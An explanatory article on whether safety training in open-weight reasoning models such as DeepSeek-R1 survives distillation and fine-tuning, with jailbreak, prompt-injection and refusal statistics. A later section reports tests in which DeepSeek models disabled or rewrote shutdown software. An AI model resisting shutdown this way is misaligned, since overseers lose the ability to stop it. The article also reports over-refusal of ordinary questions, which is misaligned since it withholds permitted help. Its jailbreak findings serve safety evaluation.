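# How Much Safety Training Survives When Open-Weight Reasoning Models Are Distilled or Fine-Tuned

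## What is safety training, and how can others change a released model?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. Developers usually also give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Some developers keep the finished model on their own servers. Others release it as an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Most people who alter one have ordinary reasons. A company may train the model further on its own documents, or use its output to teach a smaller model that runs on cheaper hardware. Even when these projects have nothing to do with safety, they change weights that the refusals depend on. How much of the safety training survives has to be measured, and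 the original developer cannot do this at release because other people make the changes later.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a convenient example of this process because DeepSeek described R1's training in some detail, tested the model with and without its external filter, and published six smaller models made from R1's training data. Developers have since published much stronger open models.

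### How a reasoning model is made

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to refuse anything. Instruction tuning then turns it into an assistant, mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to imitate example responses. In RL, the model produces its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

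Reasoning training and safety training both use imitation and reward. In reasoning training, the model imitates long worked traces or is rewarded for correctly solving problems with checkable answers. In safety training, it imitates example refusals or receives a lower reward for harmful responses. The order of the stages varies between developers, and the stages often overlap.

DeepSeek trained R1 for safety last. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, and fine-tuned it on a few thousand long reasoning examples. It then ran RL on mathematics, coding, science and logic, rewarding correct answers and traces that stayed in one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate several solutions to each of a large set of new problems and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000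 other samples, including writing, translation and factual questions, then returned to the original V3-Base and trained it on the combined set. Finally, DeepSeek ran a second round of RL and introduced a reward for harmlessness late in that round.

That reward came from a separate model trained on ranked responses, and DeepSeek applied it to 12,000 questions. It graded the whole response, including the reasoning trace, while the reward for helpfulness graded only the final part. On a Chinese test of short factual questions, R1 scored 63.7%, below the 68.0% of DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning model built on the same base. DeepSeek attributes the gap mainly to R1's tendency to refuse certain queries after the safety stage, and says R1's accuracy would be over 70% without that stage.

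Reasoning models also refuse differently from ordinary chat models, which usually refuse in the opening words of a reply. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, examined R1 and the largest of its distilled models and found that the trace usually determines whether the model refuses. The model refuses when it assesses the request's safety in the trace and concludes that the request is unsafe. It complies when it makes no such assessment or concludes that the request is acceptable. A refusal can therefore depend on one step in a long trace, and training that alters how a model writes its traces may alter its refusals too, even if no training example mentions a harmful request. On most of their benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues also rated the traces less safe than the answers that followed, so a reader of the trace may find material that the answer withholds.

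### What open weights allow that an API does not

Most people use large models through an application programming interface (API) or an app built on one, which sends their text to the host's computers and returns the model's response. The host can log requests, close accounts, screen inputs and outputs, and replace the model at any time. Someone who downloads the weights avoids these controls. They can run the model without any record, skip the reasoning, train the model further, edit the weights directly, and publish the result for others to download.

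The developer also cannot take a release back. If researchers find a flaw in R1's refusals, DeepSeek can publish a better version, but it cannot change the copies people already have. Developers who favour open release accept this. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab called open-weight models public goods provided they are safe, described release as irreversible, and proposed widening access in stages as the evidence of safety allows. The intermediate stages include monitored API access and hosted fine-tuning, where customers train a model that stays on the host's machines. The host can still tighten the rules at those stages.

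Part of a hosted model's safety often comes from systems outside its weights. DeepSeek's hosted R1 service, for example, includes what the company calls a risk control system, which people who download the model don't get. The system checks each user's query against a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a written set of safety standards, and the service may retract the response depending on V3's output.

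DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter on 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. R1 on its own gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of the questions. With the filter, that figure fell to 8.5%, while outright rejections rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. The gap was far wider for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. When DeepSeek added jailbreak templates to similar questions, 85.9% of responses were unsafe without the filter and 4.3% with it. These are the company's own tests, and another judge might classify some responses differently, but the size of the jailbreak gap leaves little doubt that most of the service's resistance to jailbreaks came from the filter. DeepSeek advises developers who deploy R1 to build a similar system, but it cannot make them do so.

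Published safety scores from tests run through a company's official service measure the weights and the filter together, so they may be a poor guide to how a downloaded copy behaves. DeepSeek's own comparison reports R1's scores with and without the filter, but its scores for rival companies' models include whatever filters those companies run.

### Three forms of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term covers several procedures that differ in what the student receives from the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes them in a common notation. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of a response, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The teacher and student assign probabilities $p_T$ and $p_S$ to the possible next tokens.

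To compare the forms, suppose a trace about a dangerous request has reached a point where the next token is either "refuse" or "help". The teacher assigns a probability of 0.7 to "refuse" and 0.3 to "help", and the student assigns 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest form is SFT on text that the teacher has written. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, adds up how improbable the student finds each of the teacher's tokens:

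$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the teacher wrote "refuse", this token adds $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$ to the loss, and training pushes the student towards refusing. But the teacher would write "help" three times in ten, and training on only that sample would push the student towards helping. The text records which token the teacher produced, not how likely the alternatives were. However, the method needs only text, so it works through an API or from a dataset that somebody else has collected. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used 350,000 R1 traces in mathematics, coding and science to build *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, its own equivalent of one of DeepSeek's students.

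A richer form has the student match the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, added up here over every position $t$ and every possible token $v$:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Agarwal and colleagues also divide by the length of the response. In the example, the divergence is $0.7 \ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 \ln(0.3/0.6) \approx 0.18$, and it falls to zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student now learns that refusal was more likely but not certain. This method requires the teacher's probabilities. Many APIs restrict access to them, but anyone who has the weights can compute them.

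Both of these methods usually train on a fixed set of texts, and Agarwal and colleagues point to a weakness in that. Once in use, the student continues its own sentences, which may drift into territory that the training texts never covered, and early errors lead to later ones. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the response and having the teacher score it. Agarwal and colleagues kept the divergence above and applied it to the student's text. Later work mostly reverses its direction. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the default objective as

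$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S} \left[ \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \big) \right]$$

where $y \sim p_S$ means that the student wrote the response. In practice developers tend to use a cheaper version which, according to *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), is also the most common. It looks only at the token that the student actually produced and gives it the score $\log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, the score is positive when the teacher finds the token more probable than the student does, and negative when it finds it less probable. A student that writes "help" in the example scores $\ln 0.3 - \ln 0.6 \approx -0.69$, and one that writes "refuse" scores about $+0.56$. RL then makes the first less likely and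 the second more likely.

None of these losses measures whether the student keeps its earlier abilities. If every prompt is a mathematics problem, the loss measures the student only on mathematics, so the student can become more or less likely to refuse a dangerous request without affecting the loss.

Distillation and other fine-tuning can update every weight in a model or train a small add-on instead. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and trains pairs of much thinner matrices, whose product is added to the originals. The thin matrices hold only a small fraction of the model's parameters, so training needs far less memory and produces a small file that people can share separately or merge into the weights. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) applies LoRA to a distilled R1 model with eight billion parameters and describes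 fine-tuning a model of that size on a single graphics processor as feasible.

### How DeepSeek made the R1 distilled models

DeepSeek used the simplest form of distillation. It took six existing models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and fine-tuned each for two to three passes over the same set of about 800,000 samples. It expected that RL would improve the models considerably, but left it out to show what distillation could do by itself.

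Of the 804,745 samples, 395,285 are mathematics and 211,129 are code. Science and logic contribute about 10,000 each, and the remaining 177,812 are general samples, such as creative writing, open-ended questions and role-play. The breakdown has no category for safety. The general samples may include some refusals, since DeepSeek took part of them from V3's fine-tuning data, but at least three quarters of the students' training data was technical problem-solving.

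According to DeepSeek's detailed account, the students were trained on the same samples as R1 before its second round of RL, though DeepSeek often describes these samples as R1's output. The reasoning samples came from a partly trained model that had not yet received the harmlessness reward. The students also skipped the stage in which DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless, so any refusals they have must come from the general samples or from the model that each student was before.

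That earlier model is the parent model, which is different from the teacher. The parent supplies the weights that training starts from, and it is the baseline for measuring what is lost when the model is changed. DeepSeek's report and model card both list all six parents.

| Distilled model | Parent model | Safety training in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None: base model for mathematics |
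| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None: base model for mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | None: base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | None: base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | None: base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes: instruction-tuned and safety-trained |

Qwen and Meta add "Instruct" to the names of models they have tuned as assistants. Of the parent models DeepSeek used, only Llama 3.3 has that label, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as safety-aligned. DeepSeek says it chose Llama 3.3 because it reasoned slightly better than Llama 3.1, so it does not seem to have included the one safety-trained parent as a test of safety.

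Later accounts often misidentify the students' parent models. NVIDIA, which distributes the 8B Llama student, lists its parent as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) describes the 7B student as a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, but DeepSeek names the mathematics version. DeepSeek's wording may have contributed to the confusion, because its column of parent models is headed "Base Model" even though one of them is not a base model in the usual sense.

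This mistake can make a model seem to have lost safety training it never had. For example, a study might find that the 8B student refuses less often than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models descend from the same base model, but Meta trained only the Instruct model to refuse. Among the six, only R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B* dates to 20 January 2025, allows a true before-and-after comparison. Zhou and colleagues found it less safe than its parent on most of their tests.

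### Three changes to a released model

Distillation, as in DeepSeek's six students, trains a model to respond like a teacher whose safety may be better or worse than the parent's. Fine-tuning covers further training on any other material, such as a hospital's records or a set of programming exercises. It includes malicious fine-tuning, which aims to remove refusals or raise dangerous capabilities. Users can also remove reasoning without changing any weights, by having the model answer without first writing a trace. In a model like R1, which usually arrives at refusals in the trace, this removes the text in which the model would have judged the request.

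## How well do open reasoning models refuse as released, and how is that measured?

A small drop in refusals after distillation or fine-tuning doesn't show that safety training is durable if the parent model seldom refused as released. Refusal rates at release differ widely between open models, and the measured rate for a single model also depends on how evaluators word the requests and score the responses.

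### Attack success rate and the main benchmarks

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe response:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{unsafe responses}}{\text{harmful prompts}} \times 100\%$$

A lower ASR is safer. Despite the name, researchers also use it for plain requests that involve no attack. To compare a model before and after a change, they can divide one rate of safe responses by the other, which gives the share kept:

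$$\text{share kept} = \frac{100\% - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{100\% - \text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

The share of safe responses a model keeps after fine-tuning means little without its attack success rate (ASR) before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises the ASR from 5% to 24%, safe responses fall from 95% to 76%, so the model keeps 80% of them. If the ASR rises from 80% to 82%, safe responses fall from 20% to 18%, so the model keeps 90% of them, although it was unsafe from the start.

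*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reports baseline results for 32 open models from 13 families, with between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters. The researchers, from Huawei, ran every open model on their own machines with its recommended settings, so no company's filter affected the results. They used about 22,000 prompts from five public datasets, and sent each prompt once unchanged and four times with attacks aimed at the model's reasoning. Ten of the models can answer with or without reasoning and were tested both ways, which makes 42 setups. Multiplying 42 × 5 × 22,000 roughly accounts for the 4.6 million calls they report.

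| Dataset | Harmful prompts used | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Direct instructions to do something harmful |
| HarmBench | 200 | The standard subset of a 400-prompt test covering seven categories of harm |
| XSTest | 200 | Unsafe requests, which the dataset pairs with 250 safe ones |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,236 | 44 kinds of harmful behaviour and 20 jailbreak methods |
| StrongREJECT | 11,573 | Harmful requests combined with 36 jailbreak methods |

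Li and colleagues average the five ASRs with equal weight, so AdvBench's 520 prompts count as much as StrongREJECT's 11,573. Pooling the prompts would give about 96% of the weight to SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, the two datasets with jailbreaks. For example, a model with an ASR of 40% on each of those two datasets and 2% on each of the other three would have an equal-weight average of 17% and a pooled ASR of 38%.

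The 250 safe prompts in XSTest test for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Li and colleagues count only unsafe prompts in their ASRs, so a useless model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. Their ranking therefore cannot distinguish a model that refuses appropriately from one that refuses too much. DeepSeek found over-refusal in R1, whose safety stage made it refuse some ordinary factual questions in Chinese.

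### Model judges

People cannot read millions of responses, so researchers usually have another model judge them. Li and colleagues used Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The label it gives the same text can vary. In one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to explain how to spread fake news, and the judge labelled that response safe about 80% of the time, "controversial" 10% and unsafe 10%.

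To reduce this noise, the researchers collected nine verdicts on each response and took the majority. If the verdicts are independent and the last two labels both count as errors, a single verdict on that response is wrong 20% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong only about 2% of the time. Voting does not help when the judge mislabels a response more than half the time. If the judge is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 73% of the time.

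Li and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard leans slightly toward over-flagging. It sometimes flags a reasoning trace that merely discusses a harmful scenario, even when the model goes on to refuse. They got more consistent verdicts from a general-purpose model that first wrote a short reason, but that method is slower and costs more. The published ASRs come from Qwen3Guard.

### Scoring the trace and the answer

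A reasoning model's response contains a reasoning trace and an answer, and evaluators have to decide whether to score one or both. Li and colleagues call a response unsafe if either part is unsafe. In their test on SORRY-Bench, with reasoning on and none of the four additional attacks, Qwen3-32B wrote an unsafe trace for 16.76% of prompts, an unsafe answer for 13.30%, and at least one of the two for 21.88%.

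Adding the separate rates counts the responses with two unsafe parts twice, so the overlap is

$$16.76\% + 13.30\% - 21.88\% = 8.18\%$$

The trace was therefore unsafe and the answer safe for 16.76 − 8.18 = 8.58% of prompts. Dividing by all the unsafe traces gives 8.58/16.76, or 51%. In about half of the cases where Qwen3-32B wrote something unsafe while reasoning, it still gave a safe answer. The same calculation works for the other three models in that comparison:

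| Model | Unsafe trace | Unsafe answer | Either unsafe | Unsafe traces followed by a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.45% | 11.48% | 15.63% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.76% | 13.30% | 21.88% | 51% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.94% | 9.25% | 15.43% | 62% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.58% | 9.12% | 12.31% | 42% |

Qwen3-32B's headline ASR is either 13.30% or 21.88% for the same outputs, depending on the rule used. The rule also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3-30B-A3B's ASR is about a fifth lower than Qwen3-8B's when only answers are judged, but the two are almost equal under the either-part rule.

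Qwen3-32B also gave unsafe answers after traces that the judge considered safe, on 5.12% of prompts. An unsafe answer followed 49% of its unsafe traces and 6% of its safe ones, so the trace predicts the answer's safety strongly but imperfectly. Zhou and colleagues found R1's traces less safe than its answers on most of their benchmarks. In these results, traces were less safe than answers for only two of the four models, and the average unsafe rates for traces and answers were nearly the same.

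There is a good case for applying the stricter rule, which also counts unsafe traces, to open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can read the trace as easily as the answer. But under this rule, the judge's tendency to flag harmless discussion can affect the score. The rule also complicates before-and-after comparisons, because an ordinary chat model produces only an answer. When researchers turn one into a reasoning model and count unsafe traces, some of the increase in ASR may come from scoring the additional text.

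### Direct requests and attacks

A model's scores on direct harmful requests can be a poor guide to how it responds when people try to get around its refusals. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 0.6% in one of Li and colleagues' tests, and their most effective attack raised it to 96.5%.

Test results also depend on how the request reaches the model. Li and colleagues also tested eight commercial models, including DeepSeek V3.2, which they tested through two of DeepSeek's own interfaces. On AdvBench with no attack, its ASR was 1.73% through one interface and 40.58% through the other. Someone who runs downloaded weights controls the input format completely, so the lower figure may not apply to their copy.

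Organisations that specialise in red-teaming, or deliberately trying to break a system's safeguards, have found equally wide gaps in more recent models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with serious harm but complied with 98% to 100% of such requests under attack. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a similar gap in Moonshot AI's model, which refused nearly all direct requests but almost none under attack.

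Attacks differ greatly in strength. In Li and colleagues' study, one type raised the average ASR by 3 to 5 percentage points, and another by 35 to 41. The reported ASR also depends on whether evaluators average over attacks or use only the most successful one. A model that resists 19 jailbreaks completely and always fails against a twentieth has an average ASR of 5%, but an ASR of 100% against anyone who knows the twentieth. Similarly, Li and colleagues rank Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT among the five safest models they tested, yet one jailbreak in their datasets worked on it every time.

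Closed models can also be jailbroken with enough effort. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, although protection varied between companies. The attacker's effort is therefore a useful measure alongside ASR. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, and the estimates differed more than a hundredfold. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, for less than an estimated $14,000.

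### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a comparison of DeepSeek and American models. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

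TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the companies' APIs. That can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the others. Filters outside the weights may therefore explain some of the American models' advantage. NIST's announcement also has a political purpose and quotes the Secretary of Commerce declaring that American AI dominates. Still, the 94% figure is consistent with DeepSeek's own finding that the original R1 failed against most jailbreaks without the company's filter.

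CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the agency's method in more detail. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and ran them on its own servers with no added filter, as a person hosting the model would. It tested the American models through APIs with their developers' safeguards on, to match what the public gets. The comparison is realistic for users, but it does not isolate the effect of safety training.

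CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent each model the requests without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. CAISI used models to grade whether each response fully complied. It separately measured how many relevant details the response contained, because a jailbroken model may comply without providing anything useful. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in its responses. On sensitive biology questions, it complied less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

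CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks without malicious wording from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and tries to build a working exploit. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Ten tasks of one kind are a small sample, since a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks on average would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time. Security researchers also build exploits for legitimate reasons, so refusing these tasks might count as over-refusal. But the contrast with its refusals of maliciously worded requests suggests that GLM-5.2 responds more to a request's stated purpose than to the danger of the work.

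*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports similar behaviour in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested shortly before its planned open-weight release in July 2026. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The assessment mainly measured skill and gives no refusal rate. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the strongest American models managed on about 20 tasks.

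The agencies also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, with their outside safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The simulated network had no active defenders, but a model's failure to refuse still matters more if the model can sometimes complete such an attack.

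### Tests of DeepSeek's recent models

Some recent evaluations test how a model behaves as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools, rather than whether it refuses harmful requests. In October 2026 the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 such evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, then DeepSeek's latest model. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the group used the public API and received no funding from DeepSeek. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

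When Fangcun warned the model that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so its behaviour in ordinary use may differ. These results do not provide a baseline attack success rate, since a model could allow every shutdown and still comply with every harmful request, or resist shutdown and refuse them all.

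DeepSeek commissioned a broader evaluation of another model, V4 Pro 0813, from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The two agreed on payment in advance, and DeepSeek had no say over the findings. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026) compares the model with and without additional guardrails. Under adaptive jailbreaks, which attackers adjust in response to the model's behaviour, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

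Concordia AI considers V4 Pro 0813 substantially safer than its predecessor, and as safe as comparable open models or safer when its guardrails are on. DeepSeek's models have improved since R1, but a large part of their protection against attacks still comes from outside the weights.

### Which models do best, and where evaluators disagree

Li and colleagues rank gpt-oss-20b as the safest model overall, followed by Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. The ranking uses each model's worst result across the reasoning attacks on each dataset, so it reflects how models behave under attack. The safest families are gpt-oss, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3. The weakest are Seed-OSS, Mistral's older v0.3 model and the distilled R1 models, which mostly did worse than the models they came from.

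Size does not explain the order, since the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model did better than the 120-billion-parameter one. Newer models from Qwen and Mistral did better than their predecessors, which suggests that their developers are putting more work into safety. The researchers work for Huawei but do not seem to have favoured it, since its openPangu-Embedded-7B came out less safe than Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is more than a year older. The judge and several of the tested models come from the Qwen team, which could bias the results, but OpenAI's model still scored highest.

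Top-ranked models are also vulnerable to specific jailbreaks. One group of jailbreaks multiplied the attack success rate against Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking by 4.4, and two jailbreaks from that group multiplied the rate against gpt-oss-20b by 4.1.

Stanford's AIR-Bench scores models from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer. In results that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected, Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 0.79, GLM-4.5-Air 0.55 and R1 0.48. Among the closed models, GPT-5 scored 0.93, but xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.40, lower than R1, so keeping the weights private does not guarantee good refusals. R1 and GLM-4.5-Air both scored higher on content risks than on system and operational risks (0.54 versus 0.28 for R1, and 0.62 versus 0.29 for GLM-4.5-Air), so a test made up mostly of harmful content would give both models a better result.

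Evaluators seem to disagree most about the GLM and Kimi families. GLM-4.5-Air has the lowest combined ASR of the four models in the SORRY-Bench table above, but it falls below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the overall ranking, which includes the strongest attacks. CAISI found the newer GLM-5.2 moderately robust against a fixed set of public jailbreaks not tailored to it. Kimi K3 attempted offensive cyber operations for the government testers, while Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost all of FAR.AI's direct requests for help with attacks. The versions and tasks differ, and an agent working through a technical exercise may never encounter a request that sounds malicious.

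Most of these results can be correct at once because the evaluators measured different things. So comparing one evaluator's score for a parent model with another's score for its fine-tuned version does not show how much safety was lost. To measure that loss, researchers have to test both versions with the same prompts, judge and scoring rule.

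## How much refusal is left after a model is trained on another's reasoning?

Of DeepSeek's six original distilled models, only R1-Distill-Llama-70B was built on a safety-trained model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and so had refusals to lose. Several teams have compared the two, and their results range from a loss of more than half of the Instruct model's safe responses to a modest gain.

### Llama 3.3 before and after distillation

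Zhou and colleagues gave both models the same harmful requests in four tests and had GPT-4o judge the answers. AIR-Bench draws its prompts from government regulations and company policies. The MITRE test consists of requests for help with 377 cyberattack techniques, and the code-interpreter test consists of requests to misuse a tool that runs code. In the phishing test, the model talks to a simulated victim, and a conversation counts as safe only if the model never tries to deceive the victim.

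| Test | Prompts | Safe, Llama 3.3 | Safe, R1 student | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 52.9% | 46.0% | 87% |
| MITRE | 377 | 27.1% | 22.3% | 82% |
| Code interpreter | 500 | 70.4% | 43.2% | 61% |
| Phishing | 200 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

On AIR-Bench, the student kept 87% of the parent's score (46.0/52.9). The 0% for phishing is the least informative result, because the parent, Llama 3.3, attempted the deception in 192 of its 200 conversations, so the student had only eight safe ones to lose. The code-interpreter result is more serious, because the parent refused most of those requests and the student did not.

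The MITRE result is less certain. Treating the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.271 \times 0.729}{377} + \frac{0.223 \times 0.777}{377}} \approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 percentage points, so chance could explain a fall of 4.8 points. The falls on AIR-Bench and the code-interpreter test are far too large for that.

Any single percentage for the four tests depends on how they are weighted. Averaging the four shares gives 58%. Averaging the safe rates before dividing gives 27.9/38.6, or 72%. Pooling all 6,771 prompts gives 84%, because AIR-Bench supplies most of them. Each figure is correct for a particular mix of requests, and nobody knows what mix a downloaded model will receive.

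The losses also varied by category within AIR-Bench. Llama 3.3 outperformed the student by more than 20 percentage points in some categories, including security risks, but the student did better by 11 points on hate and toxicity.

On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, Llama 3.3 fully or partly refused 3.2% and the student 5.2%. The difference is only five prompts, but it suggests that distillation did not reduce refusals of harmless requests along with refusals of harmful ones.

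With jailbreak prompts, by contrast, the student was slightly harder to jailbreak than the parent. The attack success rate on the WildGuard set was 82.11% for the parent and 74.56% for the student, so both models still failed most of the time. The share of safe responses rose from 17.9% to 25.4%, which is 142% of the parent's share. Zhou and colleagues saw cases in which reasoning models identified the hazard in the trace and then gave a relatively safe answer.

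The student did worse against prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions meant to override the model's task. The overall attack success rate rose from 25.09% to 39.04%. The rate for direct injections, which the user types, roughly doubled from 15.80% to 33.67%, while the rate for indirect injections, which reach the model inside other material, stayed at 58.18%.

### More useful unsafe answers

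Counting unsafe answers treats a vague answer and a detailed plan as equal. Zhou and colleagues therefore took the AIR-Bench questions that both Llama 3.3 and the student had answered unsafely, and scored the answers with two reward models, which are trained to rate qualities such as helpfulness. Both reward models rated the student's answers as more helpful to the person asking. The researchers found that reasoning models usually gave more detailed and better structured responses.

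In the phishing test, Llama 3.3 graded each model's skill at deception from 0 to 5. The average score rose from 1.61 for Llama 3.3 itself to 1.96 for the student, with the largest gain in building rapport. Because Llama 3.3 scored its own output in one of the two cases, a different grader might have found a larger or smaller gap. DeepSeek's R1 also scored higher than V3, at 2.89 against 2.17, so the pattern appears in more than one pair of models.

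On AIR-Bench, unsafe answers rose from 47.1% to 54.0%, and the student's unsafe answers were more useful on average. The 87% share of safe answers kept doesn't reflect that increase in usefulness.

The table above scores only answers, not reasoning traces. Zhou and colleagues judged the student's traces separately and rated 40.4% of them safe on AIR-Bench, 20.2% on MITRE and 35.0% on the code-interpreter test. If a response counts as safe only when both its trace and its answer are safe, the student's safe rates can't be higher than these figures. The parent, Llama 3.3, produces no trace, so its rates stay the same. Under that rule, the student kept at most 76% of the parent's safe responses on AIR-Bench, 75% on MITRE and 50% on the code-interpreter test.

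### The R1 students in Chinese

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecommunications company China Unicom evaluated all six R1 students on CHiSafetyBench, a two-part Chinese-language test. The first part consists of multiple-choice questions about identifying risky content. The second consists of risky questions and measures how often a model declines (the rejection rate), offers responsible guidance (the responsibility rate), and responds harmfully (the harm rate). The team then fine-tuned the students to repair their safety and tested them again.

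| Average of six models | Comparison models | R1 students | Repaired students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 76.17% | 74.00% | 83.12% |
| Rejection rate | 60.65% | 59.36% | 66.92% |
| Responsibility rate | 55.58% | 50.65% | 65.88% |
| Harm rate | 5.58% | 3.13% | 1.55% |

The students kept 98% of the comparison models' safe behaviour when measured by rejections, and 91% when measured by responsible guidance. Harmful responses became rarer. The rejection and harm rates can move independently because many responses are neither refusals nor harmful. At least 37% of the students' responses were neither.

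However, only one of the six comparisons, for the 70B Llama, covers the same model before and after distillation. Zhang and colleagues used the Instruct version of every model as the parent, but DeepSeek lists versions without assistant tuning as the starting points for the other five. The averages therefore mostly compare DeepSeek's distilled models with models that Alibaba and Meta tuned separately from the same or similar base models.

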